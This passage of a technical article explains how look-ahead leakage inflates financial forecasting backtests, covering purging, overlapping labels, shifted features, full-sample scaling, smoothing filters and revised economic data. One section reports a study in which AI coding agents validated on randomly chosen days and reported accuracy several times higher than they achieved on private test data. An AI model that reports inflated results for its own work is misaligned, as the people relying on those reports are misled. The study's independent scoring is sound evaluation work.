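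A training label that reaches forward across the boundary does leak. For the example of 31 December 2020, the label is the return from the opening on 4 January to the opening on 2 February, so a model that trains on it has learned something about January 2021 before it forecasts that month. Nobody could have trained on this example on 4 January, because the outcome did not exist yet. The last example with a complete label by then is that of 2 December, whose label ends with the opening price on 4 January. The researcher has to delete the 20 examples from 3 to 31 December. For a test that begins at t₀, a training example from day s is usable if

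$$s+h+1\le t_0$$

where h is the horizon and the extra day comes from buying at the next morning's opening. This deletion is called purging. A walk-forward test needs it at every retraining, and a three-part split needs it at both boundaries. (It does nothing about features that already contain later data, such as an earnings figure filed under the wrong date.)

### How much neighbouring labels have in common

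The 20 deleted examples matter because labels from neighbouring days are almost the same number. A 20-day log return is the sum of 20 daily ones. The label of day t adds up the daily returns from t + 1 to t + 20, and the label of day t + k adds up those from t + k + 1 to t + k + 20, so the two sums have 20 − k returns in common. (Returns from one opening to the next give the same count.) If the daily returns are independent and have the same variance σ², the covariance of the two labels is (20 − k)σ² and the variance of each is 20σ². Their correlation is

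$$\operatorname{corr}(y_t,\,y_{t+k})=\frac{20-k}{20}\qquad\text{for } 0\le k\le 20$$

| Days apart | Daily returns in common | Correlation between the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

A thousand consecutive labels therefore contain only about 50 that don't overlap. The inputs overlap too, since two 60-day windows that end a day apart share 59 days. If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of days to training and 20% to testing, there is a 96% chance that the day before or after a given test day is in the training set. A model can then score well by finding the most similar training window and repeating its label.

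Cross-validation can put training data on both sides of a test block. Purging then removes about 20 examples before the block, whose labels run into it, and about 20 after it, whose labels share returns with the last test labels. An embargo adds a further gap after the block, because nearby days are similar in more than their labels. Volatile weeks tend to follow volatile weeks, and the 60-day windows of later training examples still contain returns from the test period. There is no exact rule for the width of an embargo, but Li recommends gaps equal to the label horizon plus two to three times the period over which the features and errors stay correlated.

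Studies leave gaps of quite different widths between training and test data. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) purges 21 days and embargoes another 21. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) removes five days around each test block. It acknowledges that some test blocks come before their training data, which would be impossible in practice, and it uses a time-ordered method instead for some analyses.

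### Skill from pure noise

Li uses artificial data to show how much apparent skill a random split can create. The returns were 3,000 independent random numbers, so no model could forecast them. The labels were 20-day sums, and the inputs were four moving averages of past returns. The model was a nearest-neighbour rule, which finds the training day with the most similar inputs and repeats its label. Li measured the IC as the correlation over time between forecasts and outcomes, and averaged it over eight runs.

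With random five-fold cross-validation, the IC was 0.318. It was 0.004 when each fold was an unbroken stretch of time, and 0.000 when purging was added. The standard error was 0.012 each time. Random and unbroken folds leave the same amount of future data in the training set, and differ only in how close those data are to the test days. When Li varied this distance directly, the IC was 0.340 with all other days available for training. It fell to 0.134 when Li excluded two days on each side of the test day, to 0.023 with eight days and to 0.004 with twelve.

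A nearest-neighbour rule is the worst case because it memorises every training example. A linear model with four inputs cannot store thousands of labels and would gain much less from a random split. A neural network with hundreds of thousands of weights is probably closer to the nearest-neighbour rule, although Li did not test one.

### AI agents that chose their own validation

Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, found the same leak in real futures prices. They asked AI agents, language models that write and run their own code, to build forecasting models from data with one row per instrument per day and 178 features. Bencsik and colleagues hid the dates and instrument names so that a language model could not use what it had read about past markets. The label was the return over days t + 2 to t + 21, adjusted for volatility and ranked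 across instruments.

The agents received labels for the training years only. A practice year followed after a gap of 41 days, then another gap and four private test rounds of about a year each. Since a label is complete after 21 days, no training label reached the practice year. Each agent held out validation data of its own choosing from the training years and reported the rank IC its model achieved on that data. Bencsik and colleagues could then compare the reported IC with the result in the private rounds. They ran each of ten prompts five times on each of four Claude models from Anthropic. Of the 200 runs, 162 produced both a valid forecast and a reported IC.

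The agent validated on randomly chosen days in 28 runs, and 26 of them overstated the IC by more than 0.2. Typical ICs in the private rounds were between 0.10 and 0.13, so the reported skill was often at least three times the real skill. In the 115 runs that validated on a later period, the median difference between the reported and actual IC was −0.009. Three of these runs, all by the smallest model, greatly overstated the IC for reasons not apparent from their descriptions of the method. One prompt prescribed cross-validation with a gap between the folds, and no run under that prompt overstated its IC by more than 0.049.

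The agents chose their own validation method, so the comparison is not a randomised experiment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 held out random days in 18 of its 35 runs on seven of the prompts, and Claude Fable 5.1 never did. Weaker agents may also make other mistakes. Still, 26 of 28 against 3 of 115 is a large difference, and it appears where overlapping labels would be expected to produce it. All the runs share one market history, and Bencsik and colleagues inferred the validation method from the agents' own descriptions. They also run the platform that supplied the data and the private rounds, which gives them an interest in showing that independent scoring is necessary.

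### Windows cut before the split

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, tested the related mistake of cutting a series into windows before dividing the windows into training and test sets. They trained an LSTM on 1,462 daily temperatures and compared this "leaky" order with a "clean" one, where they divided the series first and then cut windows within each part. They measured root mean squared error (RMSE) and repeated the experiments several times. The ten-fold tests used unbroken blocks of time.

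| Window (days) | Horizon (days) | Ten-fold, clean | Ten-fold, leaky | Apparent error reduction, ten-fold | Apparent error reduction, 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.936 | 1.865 | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 1 | 1.761 | 1.635 | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.731 | 1.648 | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2 | 2.087 | 1.684 | 19.3% | −2.5% |
| 10 | 3 | 2.893 | 2.299 | 20.5% | 2.6% |

A second simple design, with 70% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, also stayed just under 5%. Albelali and Ahmed conclude that ten-fold cross-validation is far more vulnerable to leakage than simple splits.

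It is unclear what the comparison isolates. In the 80/20 split with a one-day horizon, cutting the windows before splitting the data causes no leakage. The first test windows include some training temperatures, which is legitimate, and every training label comes before the first test label. The small differences in the last column are therefore what one would expect from chance and from the slightly different test days, since splitting first drops the first days of each test part.

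In the ten-fold tests, both versions train on later data, so even the clean one has look-ahead. Cutting the windows before splitting the data lets about a dozen of some 1,300 training windows per fold contain test temperatures, and only as inputs. That seems too few to reduce the error by 20%. The results are also erratic. The clean two-day forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.47 across repeats, more than the 0.40 difference between the two versions. The leaky error fell from 1.865 to 1.684 when the horizon rose from one day to two, although forecasting further ahead should be harder. Unlike returns, temperatures have strong seasons, and each label here is a single day's value, so the labels don't overlap. The 20.5% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much a random split would inflate the apparent accuracy of share return forecasts.

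### When ordinary cross-validation is valid

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series prediction*, showed that ordinary cross-validation can still be used for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. These models forecast a series using only a fixed number of its own past values. If such a model captures all the dependence in the series, its error on one day is unrelated to its error on another, so the researcher can treat the examples as separate cases. In their simulations and one real example, cross-validation compared well with testing on a final period. The result matters most for short series, where a walk-forward test would start with almost no data.

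Hewamalage, Bergmeir and colleagues check this condition by testing whether the model's errors are correlated over time, for instance with the Ljung–Box test. If they are, the model has missed a pattern, and cross-validation will underestimate its true error. They exclude recurrent networks because these carry a state along the whole series, and a random split leaves gaps in that series. For series that are not short, they generally prefer a time-ordered test.

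Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that uncorrelated errors are not enough. Let μ be the predictable part of an observation, ε its unpredictable part with variance σ², and μ̃ the forecast by a model fitted to all the other observations. The expected squared error in cross-validation is

$$\sigma^2+\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}E(\mu_i-\tilde\mu_i)^2-\frac2T\sum_{i=1}^{T}E(\tilde\mu_i\,\varepsilon_i)$$

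The first term is the same for every model, and the second is what the researcher wants to compare. The third should be zero, but in a time series it usually isn't. Today's value is the label of one example and an input to the next, which stays in the training set. Today's shock therefore influences the fitted model and, through it, the forecast for today. This bias can change which model appears best, but it disappears as the sample grows because a single shock has less influence. Lusompa's argument is algebraic and gives no estimate of the bias's size in practice.

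Forecasts of 20-day returns fail the original condition. The labels of two neighbouring days share 19 daily returns, and because those returns are hard to predict, even the best possible model would have strongly correlated errors. One-day returns could satisfy the condition, but many financial models also use volumes, earnings or other inputs that a purely autoregressive model excludes. Pooling shares causes another problem if a researcher assigns rows at random, because half the shares on a given Monday may be in the training set and the other half in the test set. Shares tend to move together, so the training half carries information about the test half.

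Markets also change, but the results of Bergmeir and colleagues apply only to series whose statistical behaviour stays the same. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) warns that random cross-validation can leak information from future market regimes into tuning, feature construction and the final model. Unbroken folds and a long embargo don't prevent this. Li's noise experiment could not reveal the leak because its artificial market never changed.

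An experiment by Cerqueira and colleagues found time-ordered tests more reliable on changing series. Hewamalage and colleagues object that the experiment's models made no attempt to adjust for the changes, and that cross-validation may become valid again after a transformation that makes the series stable. They add that a time-ordered test can also mislead if the market starts to behave differently after the test period ends.

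### Choosing on the test period

A researcher can keep the training and test data properly separated in time and still leak information from the test period by using its results to make choices. Early stopping is a common case. A network trains in repeated passes over the data, and its error on unseen data usually falls for a while and then rises, so the researcher keeps the version with the lowest error. If the unseen data are the test period, the test outcomes have determined how long the model trained. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* avoids this by using the last 20% of each training set to decide when to stop.

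The same applies to any setting that a researcher picks by its test score. If each of N worthless models has a score with standard deviation ς around zero, the best of them scores up to about

$$\varsigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

by luck, as Li notes. Over five years of returns, a strategy with no skill has a measured annual Sharpe ratio that varies around zero with a standard deviation of roughly 0.45. After 100 independent attempts, the formula gives about 1.4 for the best one, and the average best is about 1.1. Real attempts resemble each other, so 100 of them have the effect of fewer independent ones.

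In the experiment by Bencsik and colleagues, 59 of the runs with time-ordered validation were also tuned on the period used to report their IC. Among the runs the method could account for, the reported IC was overstated by at most 0.037. That is small compared with the leak from random-day splits, but larger than the IC of 0.02 that a respectable strategy achieves.

Tuning also makes other leaks worse. With randomly chosen validation days, the settings that let the model memorise best get the highest scores, so the researcher ends up with a worse model as well as an inflated figure. This may have happened to Sonnet and Haiku, the smallest model, on a prompt that asked for a particular kind of decision-tree model. They overstated their IC by a median of 0.400 and 0.448. In the private rounds they reached only 0.056 and 0.061, against 0.115 for Opus and 0.107 for Fable.

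A separate validation period prevents the test data from influencing these choices, but a short one can be a poor guide. On the platform of Bencsik and colleagues, the practice year went against the pattern of the training history. Across 361 models, the practice score had a correlation of −0.62 with the average score in the later rounds. Eight agents reversed their forecasts because of the practice year and staked virtual money on the reversed forecasts. Of the 25 stakes on reversed forecasts, 24 lost, compared with 16 of the 714 other stakes. Nothing leaked, since the practice year came first, but the agents had relied too heavily on one unusual year.

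Repeated backtests on the same years gradually turn a test period into a validation period. A researcher who sees a poor result for 2021 to 2024, changes the features and runs the test again has used the outcomes of those years to design the model. David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction in 2014, the deflated Sharpe ratio, which raises the Sharpe ratio a strategy must exceed as the researcher tries more variants. They later worked with Jonathan Borwein and Qiji Jim Zhu to develop an estimate of the probability of backtest overfitting, the chance that the variant with the best past results will do worse than the median variant on other data.

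Both methods need a complete count or record of the attempts, including those the researcher abandoned. Neither accounts for what other people tried. Someone who picks a model because published papers report good results for 2015 to 2020 has used those years to make the choice, even if they never ran their own code on that data. Li recommends tuning on earlier data and confirming the result on a final period that did not influence any choice. Such a period may be hard to find in the past for markets that thousands of researchers have studied, which is one reason to use private test rounds or wait for new data.

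## Controlled experiments on features, scaling and trade timing

A researcher can split the data by date, purge overlapping labels and still leak later prices into the test, because the split does not control how the code computes features or times trades. Zhang and colleagues measured how much such mistakes add to backtest results by running one backtest many times on the same time-ordered split, changing one rule at a time.

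They took daily prices and volumes from 2010 to 2024 for 439 American shares from the S&P 500 and 186 Chinese shares from the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The walk-forward tests covered each year from 2016 to 2024. Besides the LSTM and the Transformer, they tested four simpler methods. The first, a momentum rule, scores each share by its return over the past 20 days and needs no training. The second is ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, and the third is LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. The fourth is a small neural network that also receives averages of the features of related shares.

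Every day, the simulated portfolio holds the tenth of shares with the highest scores, in equal amounts, and pays 5 basis points (0.05%) on what it trades. In the clean version, the features stop at the close of day t and the portfolio buys at the next morning's opening price. The gain from a leak is the Sharpe ratio under the changed rule minus the Sharpe ratio of the clean version, for the same market, model, horizon and cost.

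### The five changed rules

Many features are statistics of a trailing window, such as the average volume of the past 20 days. Zhang and colleagues moved these windows three days ahead. If R stands for a statistic of the series x over the w days that end on day t, the changed feature is

$$\tilde{R}_w[x]_t = R_w[x]_{t+3}$$

A seven-day moving average left on its "centred" setting covers days t − 3 to t + 3. A five-day average of returns covers days t − 1 to t + 3. If daily returns are independent and equally variable, that average has a correlation of nearly 0.6 with the return over the next five days, because the two share three days.

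The next change concerns scaling. The clean version takes each feature's mean μ and standard deviation σ from the training years, while the changed version takes them from the full sample, including the test years:

$$\tilde{x}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad (\mu,\sigma)=\begin{cases}\text{statistics of the training years} & \text{(clean)}\\ \text{statistics of all years} & \text{(changed)}\end{cases}$$

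Unlike in instance normalisation, each feature has one mean and one standard deviation for the entire panel of shares.

The graph of related shares can also contain later data. On the first trading day m of each month, the clean version computes the correlations between all pairs of shares over the previous 252 trading days. It ignores their signs, keeps the five strongest for each share, and turns them into weights W that add up to 1. The model then receives the weighted average of the related shares' features:

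$$\bar{x}_{i,t}=\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_{j,t}$$

The changed version computes the correlations from day m − 126 to day m + 126, so half the window lies after the start of the month. The features x still stop at day t.

Two changes affect the time of the trade. In the same-close version, the forecaster uses day t's closing price to choose shares and also buys them at that price. The label y and the one-day profit r both run from close to close:

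$$y_{i,t}=\log\frac{C_{i,t+h}}{C_{i,t}},\qquad r_{i,t}=\frac{C_{i,t+1}}{C_{i,t}}-1$$

Nobody can do exactly this, since the closing price is not final until trading stops. An investor could approximate it by computing the scores from prices a few minutes before the close.

The same-day-open version is further from reality. It is the impossible trade described earlier, a purchase at day t's opening price based on the whole day's data:

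$$y_{i,t}=\log\frac{O_{i,t+h}}{O_{i,t}},\qquad r_{i,t}=\frac{O_{i,t+1}}{O_{i,t}}-1$$

To see what this gives the model, split the price change into the part during the day and the part overnight:

$$\frac{O_{t+1}}{O_t}=\frac{C_t}{O_t}\times\frac{O_{t+1}}{C_t}$$

The features already contain the first factor, so the model can pick the shares that rose most during the day and buy them at that morning's price. Only the overnight move remains uncertain.

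### Results

The table shows the clean Sharpe ratio at the five-day horizon and the amount that each change added to it.

| Market and model | Clean | Shifted features | Same-day open | Full-sample scaling | Graph with later returns | Same close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Transformer | −0.20 | +9.19 | +6.09 | +0.38 | +0.26 | +0.41 |
| US, LSTM | 0.25 | +4.67 | +4.26 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.21 |
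| US, ridge | 0.68 | +19.43 | +21.65 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| China, Transformer | −0.01 | +12.40 | +10.79 | +0.08 | +0.37 | +0.08 |
| China, LSTM | 0.43 | +10.31 | +7.64 | −0.14 | −0.23 | −0.07 |
| China, ridge | 0.84 | +21.70 | +26.16 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.16 |

With same-day-open trading, the American ridge portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 22.3. If daily returns followed a normal distribution, such a portfolio would lose money on about 8% of days, compared with 48% at the clean ratio of 0.68. When Zhang and colleagues raised trading costs tenfold to 50 basis points, the clean ridge ratio in the US fell to −2.43, but the portfolios with the two large leaks still had ratios of 14.67 and 14.73.

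Shifted features helped the LSTM and the Transformer in all nine test years in both markets. Same-day-open trading did too, except in one year for the LSTM in the American market at the five-day horizon.

Only one of the two large leaks affected the momentum rule. Shifting the features did not change its results, because the shift left its only input, a 20-day return, unchanged. Trading at the same day's open raised its Sharpe ratio by about 5.4 in the US and 6.3 in China, although the rule has no parameters to fit. The 20-day return up to the close of day t includes that day's price move, so the portfolio buys shares at the opening price partly because they rose later in the day.

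Zhang and colleagues checked the cause in two experiments with ridge regression on 2024 data. In the first, a practical version of Fonseca's criterion, they altered the data after the forecast origin. The clean scores stayed the same, while the scores from shifted features changed substantially. In the second, they replaced day t's high, low, close and volume with values available at the opening. The same-day-open Sharpe ratio fell by 35.35 in the US and 20.43 in China, while the clean version changed only slightly.

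### Sequence models and the smaller gains

The LSTM and the Transformer gained less from the large leaks than ridge regression did, but this may reflect their short training rather than any resistance to leakage. Each made a single pass over at most 12,000 examples in batches of 512, which is about 24 weight updates. Six years of data on more than 400 shares contain roughly 600,000 examples. A Transformer trained for longer would probably have made more use of the leaked features, and it might also have done better than −0.20 without them.

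The brief training also makes the small gains hard to interpret. In the US, three unrelated changes each raised the Transformer's five-day ratio by between 0.26 and 0.41, most likely because the clean run came out low by chance. The same three changes lowered the ratio for the Chinese LSTM. The Transformer's 0.38 gain from full-sample scaling is therefore weak evidence of a leak. Averaged over the four non-linear models and both horizons, full-sample scaling added 0.09 in the US and −0.01 in China.

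Graphs with later returns may be a small but real leak. They raised the ratio of the network built to use them by 0.06 to 0.32 in all four combinations of market and horizon. These gains are far smaller than a gain of 20, but the largest took the ratio from 0.51 to 0.83, an improvement that many researchers would publish as evidence for a new model. Zhang and colleagues tested statistical significance only for the two large leaks, so the experiment leaves open whether the small ones are harmless.

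It makes sense that the graph leaks less than the shifted features. Similar companies, such as two banks, tend to stay correlated for years, so later returns change the list of related shares only a little. The graph also omits the signs of the correlations, and a strong correlation does not show whether either share will rise.

### From impossible rules to ordinary mistakes

Zhang and colleagues designed the rules to be impossible, and present the gains as a diagnosis of the backtest. Most researchers would look for a bug if they saw a ratio of 20. A more ordinary mistake might put later data into only one feature out of fifty, or use data from one day ahead instead of three. The experiment did not vary the size of the leak, so it doesn't show how quickly the gain shrinks as the leak gets smaller.

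Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *The Illusion of Alpha*, tested a less direct leak on artificial prices for 30 shares over ten years. They scaled features with rolling statistics whose window extended 16 days into the future. This raised the Sharpe ratios of three kinds of classifier from 0.15–0.57 to 1.15–2.84. Random cross-validation raised the ratio of one of them, the tree-based XGBoost, from 0.17 to 1.75. These results are more worrying than a ratio of 20 because a reader could believe them. However, the experimenters chose the rules that generated the prices, so the leaks might raise the ratio by more or less on real shares.

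Real projects can also contain several mistakes at once, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested each alone. The combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate effects. If shifted features already nearly reveal the target, a second leak can add little, but two weak leaks might reinforce each other.

The clean figures are probably too high for every version, because the panels do not reproduce the lists of companies that investors had on each past date. The portfolio also never shorts a share, so part of its clean ratio may be the reward for owning shares while the market rose. Neither problem has much effect on the gains of one version over the other, since both versions in each comparison use the same shares and portfolio rule.

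### Why full-sample scaling did so little

Let μ and σ be the statistics from the training years, and μ′ and σ′ those from the full sample. If z is the clean value of a feature and z′ the leaky one, then

$$z'=\frac{x-\mu'}{\sigma'}=a\,z+b,\qquad a=\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'},\quad b=\frac{\mu-\mu'}{\sigma'}$$

In that test, a and b are the same for every share and date. A linear model cancels the change by dividing its coefficient by a and adjusting its intercept, so its forecasts stay exactly the same. Ridge regression can't cancel it perfectly because its penalty depends on the size of the coefficients. But with 600,000 rows and the penalty Zhang and colleagues used, the shrinkage is only about two parts in a million, and their ridge results were unchanged to two decimal places.

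Decision trees behave in much the same way because they split the data at thresholds, which move with the scale. LightGBM gained between 0.00 and 0.04. A neural network lacks this exact protection because the size of its inputs affects how it trains, but a and b still contain nothing that favours one share over another. Bhand and Joshi likewise found only minor distortions from full-sample standardisation and from full-sample principal component analysis, which combines many features into a few.

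Scaling each share by its own full-sample statistics leaks future prices into the model's inputs. Suppose two shares both cost 100 dollars on the first day. One then rises steadily to 400 and the other falls steadily to 50. The first has a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 86.6, so its opening price becomes −1.73. The second has a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 14.4, so its opening price becomes +1.73. The prices were identical, but the share that will rise gets the lower number. The model can learn to buy shares with low scaled prices, a rule that works in both the training and test years.

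The leak is large here because prices trend. It would be far smaller with returns as inputs, because a share's average daily return is usually only a few hundredths of its standard deviation.

Full-sample scaling is also more dangerous in a short sample. One extra year barely changes the statistics of a 14-year panel, but if the sample contains two calm training years and a test year with a crash, full-sample scaling makes the crash inputs much less extreme. A live model would have received inputs far outside its training range and might have produced absurd forecasts. The ridge penalty also has more influence when there are few rows, so even a linear model is no longer nearly immune to this leakage.

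Minimum–maximum scaling depends on the two most extreme observations:

$$\tilde{x}=\frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}$$

If the minimum and maximum come from a share's whole history, a scaled price of 1 marks the highest price in the sample, and the share never trades above it afterwards. A model trained on many shares could learn to sell near 1. If the minimum and maximum come only from the training years, a share that later doubles would have scaled prices well above 1, and a network whose output cannot exceed 1 would fail to follow it, a weakness that full-sample scaling hides. *Development of a hybrid method for stock trading* (2022) classifies both minimum–maximum scaling and standardisation as look-ahead bias when applied to the whole series, and notes that a live trader could not use them that way.

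### Timing errors can also lower a result

The same-close version changed little because its features contain nothing later than the purchase price. Trading at the same day's open does use data from after the purchase, and every model in the experiment gained from it. The gains arose partly because Zhang and colleagues changed the label along with the trade, so the trained models could learn to exploit the error.

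Chan and Lee (2026), in *QuantCortex*, kept the portfolio decisions fixed and changed only the accounting. They tested four strategies on nine US sector funds and ten single-country stock funds. From 2018 to 2025, each strategy chose a portfolio once a month after the close and bought it at the next close. In the erroneous version, the new portfolio also earned the return of the trading day that ended just before it was chosen.

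| Strategy | Sectors, correct | Sectors, erroneous | Countries, correct | Countries, erroneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term reversal | 0.439 | 0.055 | 0.197 | −0.186 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.529 | 0.409 | 0.314 | 0.244 |
| Momentum across funds | 0.596 | 0.572 | 0.329 | 0.313 |
| Momentum of each fund | 0.494 | 0.526 | −0.018 | 0.044 |

The reversal strategy buys the funds that fell most over the past five days, in the hope that they will recover. Crediting it with the return on the last of those days tends to add a loss, because the funds were chosen for having fallen. Its average annual return fell by about seven percentage points in both sets of funds, or roughly 0.6 points for each monthly decision. The momentum strategies look back over about a year, so a single day's return has little effect on which funds they choose. The rise for the strategy based on each fund's momentum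 is small enough to be chance.

A low Sharpe ratio therefore doesn't prove that the timing is right. A timing error can also change which model appears best. In the sector funds, the boosted trees beat each fund's momentum under correct timing but lost to it under incorrect timing. Chan and Lee chose only funds that still exist and had access to the market history while developing the study, but this matters little when comparing two ways of accounting for the same trades.

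### Filters applied to a whole series

Many forecasters clean a price series before training, by smoothing it or by splitting it into slow and fast components. If they do this once for the whole series, the effect is like that of the shifted window. Most such methods replace each value with a weighted sum of its neighbours:

$$s_t=\sum_{k=-K}^{K} g_k\,x_{t-k}$$

The terms with negative k are later values. Take the simplest case, a three-day centred average. If r is the change in price from one day to the next, the smoothed price differs from the actual price by

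$$s_t-x_t=\frac{x_{t-1}+x_t+x_{t+1}}{3}-x_t=\frac{r_{t+1}-r_t}{3}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r_{t+1}=3\,(s_t-x_t)+r_t$$

A model that receives both the actual and the smoothed price can compute tomorrow's change exactly. If the prices are 100, 100, 100 and 105, the smoothed price on the third day is 101.67, and the formula gives the next day's rise of 5.

Wavelet denoising uses a set of such filters to separate slow movements from fast ones, shrinks the small fast movements towards zero, and adds the components back together. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) proves that the filters are symmetric in one version, the empirical wavelet transform. Components computed from the whole series must therefore contain information from later values.

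Empirical mode decomposition leaks future data in a different way. It draws one smooth curve through the local peaks of the series and another through the troughs, subtracts the average of the two curves, and repeats the process to extract slower and slower components. But a price is a local peak only if the next price is lower, so the upper curve's value today depends on tomorrow's price.

*A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) describes the usual mistake as one-time decomposition, in which a researcher decomposes the full series and then divides the components into training and test sets. It cites earlier work showing that each new data point significantly alters the earlier components. This suggests checking a method by decomposing the series up to day t, decomposing it again up to day t + 1, and comparing the two values for day t. If they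 differ, later data affect earlier components. Hewamalage and colleagues extend the warning to software that summarises a whole series in a few descriptive numbers, when the properties it measures change over time.

Some forecasters denoise only the training period as a block. *WaVeFuse* (2026) does this for share indices and claims that it rules out look-ahead bias because the test period stays out of the calculation. This does keep test prices out of the training data, but each denoised training value still depends on later ones, so the model may learn to rely on information that it won't have in live use, as happens with full-window normalisation. If a researcher denoises the test period as a block too, the leak also inflates the test score.

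### Clean decomposition and its price

The strict remedy is to decompose each lookback window separately. *VMDNet* (2025), a model for electricity demand, does this with variational mode decomposition, which finds all the components of a window together by solving an optimisation problem. For a window of P values that ends at the forecast origin t, the components are

$$U_t=\mathrm{VMD}(x_{t-P+1},\dots,x_t)$$

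so nothing after t can enter. The cost is one decomposition per forecast. The most recent values also have no neighbours on their right, which makes their components the least reliable, although they matter most for the forecast. *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021) lists a partial cure, in which a simple model first extends the series with its own forecasts to give the filter something to work on. It also describes a walk-forward variant that decomposes the history up to each origin and passes only the latest part of the components to the model.

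A forecaster can instead use filters that look only backwards. Bohra and Vishwakarma (2026), in *DSTNet*, build their wavelet features this way for seven share indices and gold. Measured by mean absolute error, their model beat the naive forecast in every test, by 0.7% to 0.9% one day ahead and by 3.4% to 4.5% ten days ahead. The one-day advantage was not statistically conclusive, and a trading test showed no advantage in timing any of the seven indices. Bohra and Vishwakarma also compared 13 earlier forecasting models for finance and judged that none fully guaranteed that its calculations stop at the forecast origin, although this does not prove that any of them leaked. They did not estimate how any leakage affected the published results, since they would have had to rerun each model with a backward-looking transform.

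### Scoring against a smoothed target

Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, examine one form of the problem, which is denoising the test prices and then measuring forecast error against the denoised series. They estimate that this lowers the root mean squared error of one-day S&P 500 forecasts by 10 to 20 index points. Combined with reporting only the best of many training runs, it can lead to a published error of about 34 points when the correct figure is about 55. These estimates come from an audit of common practices rather than a paired experiment, so they are weaker evidence than the gains above.

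A short calculation supports the size of the estimate. In their test period, from September 2021 to July 2025, the naive forecast had an error of 53.16 points. Suppose daily price changes are independent and equally variable, and a researcher scores the forecast against a three-day centred average. The error of a forecast that repeats today's actual price is then

$$s_{t+1}-x_t=\frac{2r_{t+1}+r_{t+2}}{3}$$

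which has a standard deviation of √5/3, or about 0.75, times that of a daily change. The measured error falls from 53.16 to about 39.6 points, though the forecast is the same. If the forecaster repeats today's smoothed price, which already includes tomorrow's actual price, the error is 1/√3 of the original, or about 30.7 points. The naive forecast could thus match the published figure of 34 with no skill at all. Wavelet denoising is more complicated than a three-day average, so the exact reduction would differ.

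When scored without look-ahead leakage, all five linear models that Sitaula and Opitz tested did slightly worse than the naive forecast, with errors between 54.63 and 55.19 points. A published error is hard to judge unless the naive forecast's error on the same target is reported with it.

### Filling gaps

Price histories have gaps, for instance when an exchange halts trading in a share. Carrying the last known price forward uses only the past. Backward filling copies the next price into the gap, and linear interpolation draws a straight line between the last price before the gap, on day a, and the first one after it, on day b:

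$$\hat{x}_t=x_a+\frac{t-a}{b-a}\,(x_b-x_a)$$

Suppose trading in a share stops at 50 dollars and resumes ten days later at 40. Interpolation fills the gap with prices of 49, 48, 47 and so on, and a momentum feature starts to fall on the first day of the halt. If the backtest also lets the portfolio sell at 49, it records a trade that nobody could have made, based on the later price of 40.

Economic data leak in the same way when gaps between quarterly figures are filled by linear interpolation, because the value for April then contains part of the next quarter's growth. *A Comparative Study of Transformer-Based and Classical Models for Financial Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) applies stricter rules to six American shares. It fills gaps only with earlier values, ends every rolling window on day t, and fits the scaling on each training period alone. Neither the LSTM nor the Transformer consistently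 beat two older methods, a linear time-series model called ARIMA and a random forest of decision trees. The study has no leaky version for comparison, so it can't show how much the strict rules lowered the scores.

Forward filling is safe only if it begins on the day of publication. The same study delays inflation figures by a month and GDP by a quarter. FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, dates each quarter's GDP to the first day of that quarter. If the study counts the delay from that date, the model receives first-quarter GDP on 1 April, but the first official estimate normally appears towards the end of April.

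## Backtests rerun with data as first published

Even if a backtest uses first-quarter GDP only from the end of April onward, it may use a figure that nobody had in April, because statistics offices revise their figures for years and most databases keep only the newest version. A data vintage is a snapshot of a series as it stood on a particular date. A point-in-time database keeps every vintage, so a researcher can look up the figures a forecaster would have had on a given day.

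### How a figure changes after publication

The first print of an economic statistic rests partly on projections, because some of the source data arrive late. Let x with the subscript s|v be the value for month s as it stood in month v. Ghysels, Horan and Moench (2012), in *Forecasting through the Rear-view Mirror*, split the total revision of a figure that comes out a month late into two parts:

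$$x_{s|T}-x_{s|s+1}=\left(x_{s|s+13}-x_{s|s+1}\right)+\left(x_{s|T}-x_{s|s+13}\right)$$

T is the date of the final data. The first bracket on the right contains the corrections made in the first year, and the second contains all later ones. Many corrections come from seasonal adjustment. To remove the usual December peak from a series, a statistical office estimates the size of the peak from earlier and later Decembers, so the results for December 2026 change the adjusted figure for December 2024. In the 68 monthly US series that Ghysels and colleagues collected, the variance of the total revision averaged 68% of the variance of the final series, with a median of 41%.

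A statistical office may also redefine what it measures. Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, note that the headline measure of US output changed from gross national product to gross domestic product in 1992. In 1996 the government stopped valuing output at the prices of a single base year, which changed growth rates going back decades.

Some agencies re-estimate the whole history with every release. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes a monthly leading indicator for each of many economies, intended to signal turning points in the business cycle six to nine months ahead. It first removes the slow trend from each component with a Hodrick–Prescott filter, which chooses the trend values g that minimise

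$$\sum_t (x_t-g_t)^2+\lambda\sum_t\left(g_{t+1}-2g_t+g_{t-1}\right)^2$$

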